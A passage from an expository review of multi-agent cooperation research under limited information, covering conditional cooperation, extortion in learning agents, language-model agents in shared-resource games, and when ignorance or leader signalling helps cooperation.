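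| Rounds before she judges | Chance that a cooperator looks like a defector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 16 | 2% |
| 36 | 0.1% |

The chance of mistaking a defector for a cooperator is the same. A stricter player might set α at 0.1, which raises the threshold to 2.7. After 16 rounds she would almost never miss a defector, but she would wrongly accuse a cooperator about a third of the time.

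If she wrongly concludes that a partner who always cooperates is defecting, she defects and earns about 4 a round, which lifts her average back above the threshold and returns her to cooperation. The rule is less safe when both players use it, because bad luck can push both averages below 1.5. Both then defect and earn about 1 a round, which is too little to bring them back to cooperation without good luck. A partner can help by giving up some of their own payoff to raise hers, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

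### Bad luck and bad intent

To build such agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained two policies. Agents rewarded for their own catch learned to eat every fish, while agents rewarded for the combined catch learned to leave the young ones. The conditional cooperator switches between these policies. It sets its threshold for switching by simulating many games, and it allows for ordinary bad luck. In Fishery, these agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon protected themselves against the worst exploitation by defectors.

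The researchers then compared this rule with one that judges actions, using a version of the video game Pong in which both players can see everything. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so together they do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth. The action-based agent checks each of its partner's moves and estimates how much the partner would gain from any uncooperative one. In a "risky" version, a player who concedes has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

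| | Pong: judges by reward | Pong: judges by action | Risky Pong: judges by reward | Risky Pong: judges by action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against a copy of itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Score against a defector, compared with defecting too | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule does slightly better on all three measures. In the risky version, it no longer deters defectors, who earn 5.7 points more against it than cooperators do. After a defector has scored five times, there is still a 59 per cent chance that it has caused no loss, and the agent has no reason to retaliate until a loss occurs. The long-run guarantee still holds, but a game of 1,000 steps is too short to benefit from it.

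A player using the rule also can't tell a partner who meant harm from one who was unlucky. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by rolling one of two dice, one of which usually produces an equal split and one of which rarely does. A player who judges by reward would punish someone who chose the fairer die and rolled badly. They note that people make much the same mistake. In an experiment by Cushman and colleagues, subjects responded strongly to the roll and less to the choice of die. Judging the choice would be fairer, but a player can do that only if they can see it.

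Economists had studied this problem for decades under the name "imperfect monitoring". In Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel, firms see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may be due to weak demand or a firm producing too much. The firms deter cheating by starting a temporary price war whenever the price falls below a set level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out when demand is weak, because a cartel that excused every low price would invite cheating. Peysakhovich and Lerer observe that this literature mostly proves that cooperative equilibria exist in repeated matrix games, whereas they wanted a usable strategy for more complex games.

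### Working out what kind of partner it is

A player who sees every past move may still not know the other player's strategy, as in the Melting Pot tests with unforgiving partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to infer that strategy during a game. Their agents play 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, lone defection 2 and lone cooperation −1. Players choose simultaneously and see both moves afterwards. Each agent's network has memory, so it can use the whole history of the game.

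In half of their training games, the agents faced each other. In the rest, they faced simple players with randomly drawn strategies. Each strategy consisted of five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, although each was rewarded only for its own payoff. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

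- If the agents trained only against each other, they ended in mutual defection.
- If they trained with the mixture but learned at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a simple player, and in the latter case its exact strategy, they also ended in mutual defection.

In the second case, extra information destroyed cooperation. To explain why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages.

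1. They trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to identify its partner's strategy within a game and adopt the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping the larger share.
3. They let two extortionate agents play and learn from each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both gradually became more cooperative.

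Suppose player 1 extorts player 2 by always defecting after she defects and cooperating three times out of four after she cooperates. If player 2 always cooperates, she averages 0.5 a round and player 1 averages 1.25. She averages only 0.25 if she alternates, and 0 if she always defects. Her best response is therefore to cooperate every time, even though player 1 takes most of the gains. An agent that looks for the best response to the other player's strategy can be extorted in this way.

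On this account, an agent that has to discover its partner's strategy must be ready to adapt during the game, and its partner can exploit this to steer it. When agents already know what kind of partner they have, they do not need to learn from its behaviour, so neither can steer the other in this way. If an agent's partner was another learner, the agent was told only that it was a learner, not what it would do.

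The result depends partly on how the agents learn. With the researchers' method, in which an agent learns to predict the rest of the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead, cooperation was stable in the third stage. With a standard method, the extortionate agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection. All these experiments used small networks and a single game in which past moves were perfectly visible. In a game like Fishery, an agent would have to infer its partner's strategy without seeing the partner's moves.

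### Language models that watch each other

Language models can describe in words what they think other players are doing, which makes their reasoning easier to examine. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight recent models in two games for five players:

- **OpenCleanup:** players earn points by eating apples, which grow only while a shared river is clean. Cleaning takes time and earns nothing.
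- **OpenHarvest:** once someone eats an apple, another can grow in its place only while other apples hang nearby. A patch that players strip bare stays bare.

In both games, the agents also have to discover hidden rules, such as which tools clean which kind of waste. They play five trials of up to 400 steps each, with the same map and rules, and carry short notes from one trial to the next.

Each agent sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, most of it in front, and can't communicate or see anyone else's score. At every step it receives a written description of this view and a record of what it has seen every other agent do. The record omits anything that happens outside the agent's view. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent's record showed that agent D had fired 12 times and cleared 12 squares of waste.

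Guo and colleagues measured the payoffs by telling GPT-6-Luna agents to care either about the group or only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, players had both greed and fear as motives to defect, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In OpenCleanup, they had only greed, as in Chicken, because a lone cleaner among selfish players still earned more than a player did when everyone was selfish. A player in OpenCleanup who sees others cleaning therefore has a reason to stop.

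When all five agents used the same model, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents over the five trials for almost every model. After the second trial, one GPT-6-Luna agent noted that it had eaten 39 apples without cleaning anything and concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Another agent on the same team had cleared 49 squares and eaten no apples.

Watching others can also help agents share work efficiently. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful model in both games, observed which tools others were using and chose complementary ones. Having fewer cleaners can therefore indicate either specialisation or free-riding, and the total amount of cleaning helps distinguish them. Total cleaning stayed high for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, whose earnings held up or rose, while both cleaning and earnings fell for GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna,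 Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Claude Opus 5.5 agents made the orchard last much longer than other models' agents did, and averaged 13.5 points compared with 10.2 for the next best model. But their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that restraint did not benefit them, because others would take whatever they left. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". These rivals were copies of the same model, but the agents could judge each other only by their behaviour.

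Five different models also played together. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, even after noting that one of the others never cleaned. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude's agent earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the others strip every patch, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the weaker models. One Claude agent tried firing at the worst offender, but noted that one or two hits had not stopped it. An agent that is hit loses 12 steps and the time it takes to walk back.

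Each result comes from only three sets of maps and rules. Guo and colleagues also did not vary how much the agents could see, so the experiment can't show whether a wider view would have helped. But the notes suggest that the agents often failed to cooperate even when they had correctly predicted what the others would do. The free-riders in OpenCleanup were right that others would clean, and Claude's agent in the mixed OpenHarvest game was right that others would take the apples it left.

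## Does seeing less of the world make cooperation harder?

The agents in the previous section mostly had to work out what other players were doing. Players may also lack information about the world itself, such as how many fish are left in a lake. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, cite a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a rational person deciding alone can't do better with a less accurate picture of the world. The theorem doesn't extend to games, where a player's knowledge also affects how the others behave.

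### A world with a rich state and a poor state

In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) studied a simple model in which two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a world that is either rich or poor. Cooperating costs a player c in either state and gives the other player a benefit of b₁ in the rich state or b₂ in the poor one. The players' choices in each round help determine the state in the next.

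Players remember only the previous round. They have 16 possible strategies if they can't see the current state and 256 if they can, because they can then respond differently in each state. In both cases, they do the opposite of what they intended 1 per cent of the time.

The researchers modelled a population of 100 players who all play each other. Occasionally, a player either tries a random new strategy or compares payoffs with another player and tends to copy that player's strategy if it earned more. They define the value of information as the cooperation rate when everyone can see the state, minus the rate when nobody can. They call a positive value a benefit of information and a negative one a benefit of ignorance.

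Their two main examples use c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.3, so mutual cooperation earns each player 0.8 in the rich state and 0.3 in the poor state. In both games, the world stays rich only if both players cooperate. The games differ in how the world recovers:

- **Timeout game:** the poor state lasts one round, whatever the players do.
- **Conditional-return game:** the poor state lasts until at least one player cooperates.

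### Why seeing the state helps in the timeout game

In the timeout game, the population mostly cooperates if players can see the state and mostly defects if they can't. Without state information, win-stay, lose-shift is the only strategy that can sustain cooperation. Two players using it return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. With state information, players can use a variant that returns to cooperation after mutual defection only if the world is currently in the poor state.

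The table shows what a player earns by defecting once in the rich state and then returning to the strategy both players use. The figures follow from the rules of the two games.

| Round | Nobody defects | Timeout game, win-stay, lose-shift | Timeout game, state-dependent variant | Conditional-return game, win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
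| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Under win-stay, lose-shift in the timeout game, a player who cheats gains b₁ in one round and nothing in the next, whereas steady cooperation earns 2(b₁ − c) over the two rounds. Cooperation is therefore stable only if b₁ > 2c. Here b₁ is 1.8 and 2c is 2, so a player earns more by cheating.

The state-dependent variant makes the punishment longer. In the third round, both players remember mutual defection and see that the world is rich, so they defect again. In the fourth, they remember the same thing but see that the world is poor, so they cooperate. Seeing the state partly makes up for a short memory in this game, because a player who remembers only one round and can't see the state can't tell these two situations apart.

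With this variant, the stronger temptation is to defect just as cooperation resumes in the poor state. A player who cooperates at that point earns 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9 over three rounds, while one who defects earns 1.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.6. In general, cooperation is stable if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, which holds here because the left side is 2.3 and the right side is 2.

### Why ignorance does better in the conditional-return game

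In the conditional-return game, players can punish a cheat for long enough without seeing the state. After a round of mutual defection the world is still poor, and players have to cooperate for a low return before it becomes rich again, so ordinary win-stay, lose-shift is stable under the easier condition, 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. The population cooperates most of the time with or without state information, but somewhat more without it.

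Kleshnina and colleagues attribute the difference to drift. Many of the 256 strategies available to informed players differ from win-stay, lose-shift only in situations that rarely occur. One such situation is the rich state just after only one player cooperated. In a population that follows win-stay, lose-shift, this happens only if players make one mistake that turns the world poor and then another while it is recovering.

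A new strategy that responds differently in such a situation earns almost the same payoff as the old one, so it can spread by chance. Some of these strategies are easier to exploit, and once these become common, defectors can occasionally invade. Uninformed players have no such near-copies of win-stay, lose-shift, because changing any of its four instructions changes what they do in both states.

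Extra information does this harm only when strategies change through evolution or some other undirected process. Two rational players who had settled on win-stay, lose-shift could ignore it. Ignorance also helps only when payoffs have enough influence on which strategies players copy and cooperation in the rich state is valuable enough.

In another example, any defection makes the world poor, and each round of mutual cooperation then has a 0.2 probability of making it rich again. Uninformed players almost always use win-stay, lose-shift. Informed players often switch to an "ambitious" version, which stops cooperating after mutual cooperation if the world is still poor. A player using this version can exploit a partner who keeps cooperating while waiting for the world to recover. As the ambitious version becomes more common, unconditional defectors can spread too.

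### How common is a benefit of ignorance?

There are six combinations of state and number of cooperators. If each leads with certainty to either the rich or the poor state, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible games. Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64, along with two larger sets in which chance affects the next state.

| Games | Number | Effect of seeing the state |
|---|---|---|
| No chance, payoffs barely affect copying | 64 | Helps in 16, hurts in 16, no effect in 32 |
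| No chance, payoffs affect copying more | 64 | No effect in 21, helps in a clear majority of the rest |
| Chance affects one of the six transitions | 192 | Helps in most, no effect in 24 |
| All six probabilities set at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 | 46,656 | Helps in most, and the harm is often small where it hurts |

When payoffs barely affect copying, a simple rule predicts whether seeing the state helps or hurts in the 64 games without chance, except those where the world eventually gets stuck in one state. A game's score is the number of states that stay the same when both players cooperate, minus the number that stay the same when both defect. Seeing the state helps if the score is positive and hurts if it is negative. The timeout game scores 1. The conditional-return game scores 0, so its benefit of ignorance disappears when payoffs have so little effect.

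The rule fails when payoffs matter more, and the researchers found no simple replacement. Ignorance had a sizeable benefit in only two of the 64 games, including the conditional-return game. In the other games where ignorance consistently helped, there was little cooperation with or without it.

These counts give every possible game equal weight, so they don't show how often ignorance would help in real situations. The model also compares only two extremes, in which either everyone sees the state perfectly or nobody sees it.

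### When players can't tell which game they are in

Barfuss and Mann examined the cases in between. In each round, two agents face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt with equal probability. Each agent perceives the wrong game with a probability between 0 and 1/2, and at 1/2 its perception is useless. The agents learn by trial and error, treat what they perceive as the truth, and remember nothing about earlier rounds, so they can't reciprocate.

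Agents with perfect perception learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. A little noise in their perception made them worse off, because they sometimes mistook a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma and defected. Above a critical level of noise, it became stable for them to cooperate regardless of what they perceived, and they earned more this way than they had with perfect perception. Mutual defection also remained stable, so the outcome depended on how the agents started.

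The first section showed that greed shrinks when players can't tell whether they are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same reasoning explains this result. An example with simpler numbers than the paper's combines the usual Prisoner's Dilemma with a Stag Hunt in which the stag is worth 6 instead of 4. Defecting on a cooperator gains a player 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and loses 3 in the Stag Hunt. If a player perceives a Prisoner's Dilemma but is wrong with probability ν, cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting when 3ν ≥ 1 − ν, or when ν is at least one quarter. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the players still act on what they perceive, and their average payoff falls from 3.5 to about 3.2.

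The benefit depends on *both* players being ignorant. When Barfuss and Mann blurred only one agent's perception, a high level of noise led that agent to cooperate all the time. The other agent defected whenever the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and earned even more than it would have from constant mutual cooperation. The example with simpler numbers has the same pattern:

| Who can tell which game it is? | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
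|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither, and both cooperate | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Only player 1 | 5 | 3 |

If players can choose whether to find out which game they are in, that choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by looking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both look than if neither does. This fits Barfuss and Mann's suggestion that an authority or the environment may have to enforce useful ignorance, because competing individuals are unlikely to evolve it.

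The same study also found that seeing less can help a learner that has no rival. An agent harvesting a renewable resource usually earned less if it couldn't distinguish some levels of the stock. But a few of these coarse views raised its reward by about 1 per cent, apparently by making it act as if it were more patient. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which assumes a rational decision-maker, because the agent was still learning and didn't always reach the best policy even when it could see everything.

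### Hiding the progress of training

Larger groups of agents that learn with neural networks may also lack information about the learning process. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All 900 used and trained the same neural network. Each agent saw only its own last action and those of its neighbours.

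During training, agents explored by choosing partly at random, and this randomness decreased over time. The more they had explored, the less they cooperated in the test afterwards. Cooperation also fell when the researchers increased both greed and fear.

The agents couldn't see how much everyone was currently exploring or how far training had progressed. A neighbour's defection might therefore have been a random experiment or part of a settled policy. To test whether this mattered, Weng and Lee added one or both of these facts to what the agents saw:

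- **The current level of exploration** helped a little when exploration was low or moderate, but made cooperation worse when it was high.
- **The progress of training** helped considerably, but only within a narrow range of exploration levels.
- **Both together** kept cooperation stable, and it even rose slightly as exploration increased.

Partial observability therefore seems to have contributed to the collapse, though revealing only one hidden fact sometimes made things worse. Exploration stayed constant during the test, so the extra information probably helped by improving what the network learned earlier, when behaviour was changing.

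Sharing a single network may also be part of the problem. When the researchers gave each of ten groups of 90 agents its own network, heavy exploration reduced cooperation less. But these agents cooperated much less to begin with, so separate networks did not solve the problem.

### Shrinking the agents' view of the map

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let agents see either the whole map or a window of 15 by 15 squares around themselves. They used versions of two games described earlier, the river-cleaning game Clean Up with five agents and the apple-harvesting game Commons Harvest with seven.

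The agents cared about each other's results but couldn't see each other's rewards. During training, each had access to what the others saw and did, and estimated what it would have earned in their place. The researchers compared several ways of using these estimates. "Benevolent" agents favoured actions that were followed by good results for others. "Inequality-averse" agents lost reward when they were ahead of or behind the others, and judged an agent's position partly by what it was likely to earn next. This table gives the total number of apples that groups collected in Clean Up:

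| Agents | Whole map | Window, no memory | Window, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Inequality-averse, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |
| Benevolent, given others' true rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |

The benevolent agents still cooperated with the smaller view, but cooperation among the inequality-averse agents broke down. Estimates of others' current rewards still had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards, so poor estimates can't explain this.

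Mohamed and colleagues traced the failure to the look-ahead. An agent that is cleaning has eaten few apples, so it seems to be doing badly even if apples are about to grow near it. When agents see the whole map, the look-ahead counts those future apples in the cleaner's favor. With the smaller window, an agent has to judge another's prospects from a view of a different part of the map, where its own experience may be a poor guide. It then reacts to inequality that doesn't exist. Inequality-averse agents that knew the others' true rewards also collected nothing with the look-ahead, but collected 573 apples without it.

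The comparison between views is less reliable than the comparison between types of agent. Agents with the smaller window trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million, with newly chosen settings, which may explain why some groups collected more apples with less information. Total harvests also don't show which agents did the work. In the groups that knew the others' true rewards, the poorest agent earned nothing with either view.

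In Commons Harvest with the smaller window, benevolent agents without memory collected 646 apples, compared with 187 for selfish agents. Inequality-averse agents did no better than selfish ones. In both games, then, a narrow view most harmed agents whose willingness to cooperate depended on judging prospects they could not see properly.

### How a first move can reveal the state of the world

Players who can't see the state themselves can still learn about it from someone who knows more. A fishing crew that can't measure the stock may learn something by watching an experienced crew leave its nets on board.

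Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked why rational people would follow a leader who has a reason to mislead them. A team's leader may know how much the team's work is worth, but she gains if the others work harder, so they have reason to doubt her when she calls a project promising. According to *Leading the Ignorant*, Hermalin's solution is for the leader to visibly work harder when the return is high. This effort is a burden to her, so it is more credible than a promise.

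*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) turns this idea into a game small enough to solve by hand. A leader and a follower can each keep 40 pence or contribute it to a project. Each contribution pays each player the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence.

- If the return is 0, contributing is a waste.
- If it is 30, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 60 if they contribute and 40 if they don't, while a lone contributor gets 30 and the other player gets 70.
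- If it is 60, contributing is better whatever the other player does.

Suppose only the leader knows the return. If the follower can't see her choice, he expects 30 pence from contributing, so he keeps his 40. Since the leader can't influence him, she contributes only when the return is 60.

Now suppose he sees her choice before making his own, and she expects him to copy it.

1. If the return is 0, she would lose 40 pence by contributing, so she doesn't.
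2. If the return is 30, she gets 60 by contributing and 40 by keeping her money, so she contributes.
3. If the return is 60, she gets 120 by contributing and 40 by keeping her money, so she contributes.
4. When the follower sees her contribute, he infers that the return is either 30 or 60. The average is 45, which is more than the 40 he could keep, so he contributes too. When she doesn't contribute, he infers that the return is 0 and keeps his money.

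A verbal claim would not work as well, because a leader whose word persuaded the follower could gain by lying. With a return of 30, she could tell him it was 60, keep her own 40 pence, and earn 70 instead of 60.

The follower's remaining ignorance is useful. If he knew that the return was exactly 30, he would keep his money, and the leader would have no reason to contribute either. Her move tells him that contributing is worthwhile on average, without revealing whether he is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the average payoffs per round in equilibrium:

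| What the follower knows | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the return nor the leader's choice | 46.7p | 60p |
| The leader's choice but not the return | 73.3p | 73.3p |
| The return, whether or not he sees the leader's choice | 66.7p | 66.7p |

### Do people follow an informed leader?

Potters and colleagues tested this with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student was a leader or a follower for all 18 rounds, and the computer changed the pairs at random. The leader always knew the return. The researchers varied whether the follower knew it and whether he saw the leader's choice. These are the contribution rates when the return was 30 pence:

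| Does the follower know the return? | Does he see the leader's choice? | Leaders contributing | Followers contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15% | 29% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 64% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 27% |
| Yes | Yes | 27% | 9% |

When followers didn't know the return, seeing the leader's choice raised total contributions across all three returns by about half. Followers copied 81 per cent of leaders' decisions to contribute and 92 per cent of their decisions not to. Leaders seem to have expected followers to copy them, since 75 per cent of those with a return of 30 contributed in the first round.

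When followers knew the return, seeing the leader's choice made no significant difference to total contributions. This helps separate two explanations for leading by example. A follower might copy a contribution because he infers something about the project from it, or because he wants to reciprocate. Only the second explanation applies if he already knows the return. When the return was 30 pence, informed followers contributed one third of the time after a leader who had contributed, and never after one who hadn't. At that rate, a selfish leader would just break even by contributing, since it costs her a net 10 pence and gives her a one-in-three chance of gaining another 30 pence.

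In the experiment, when followers could see the leader's choice, average earnings were higher if followers didn't know the return than if they did. This matches the theory's prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, also tested Hermalin's theory, but found that people followed a leader's example more out of reciprocity than because of the information it conveyed. Potters and colleagues point out that this experiment used a more complicated game with several equilibria, none of them efficient or equal for both players. Its participants also interacted repeatedly, which gave them more opportunity to return favours than the changing pairs in Nottingham had.
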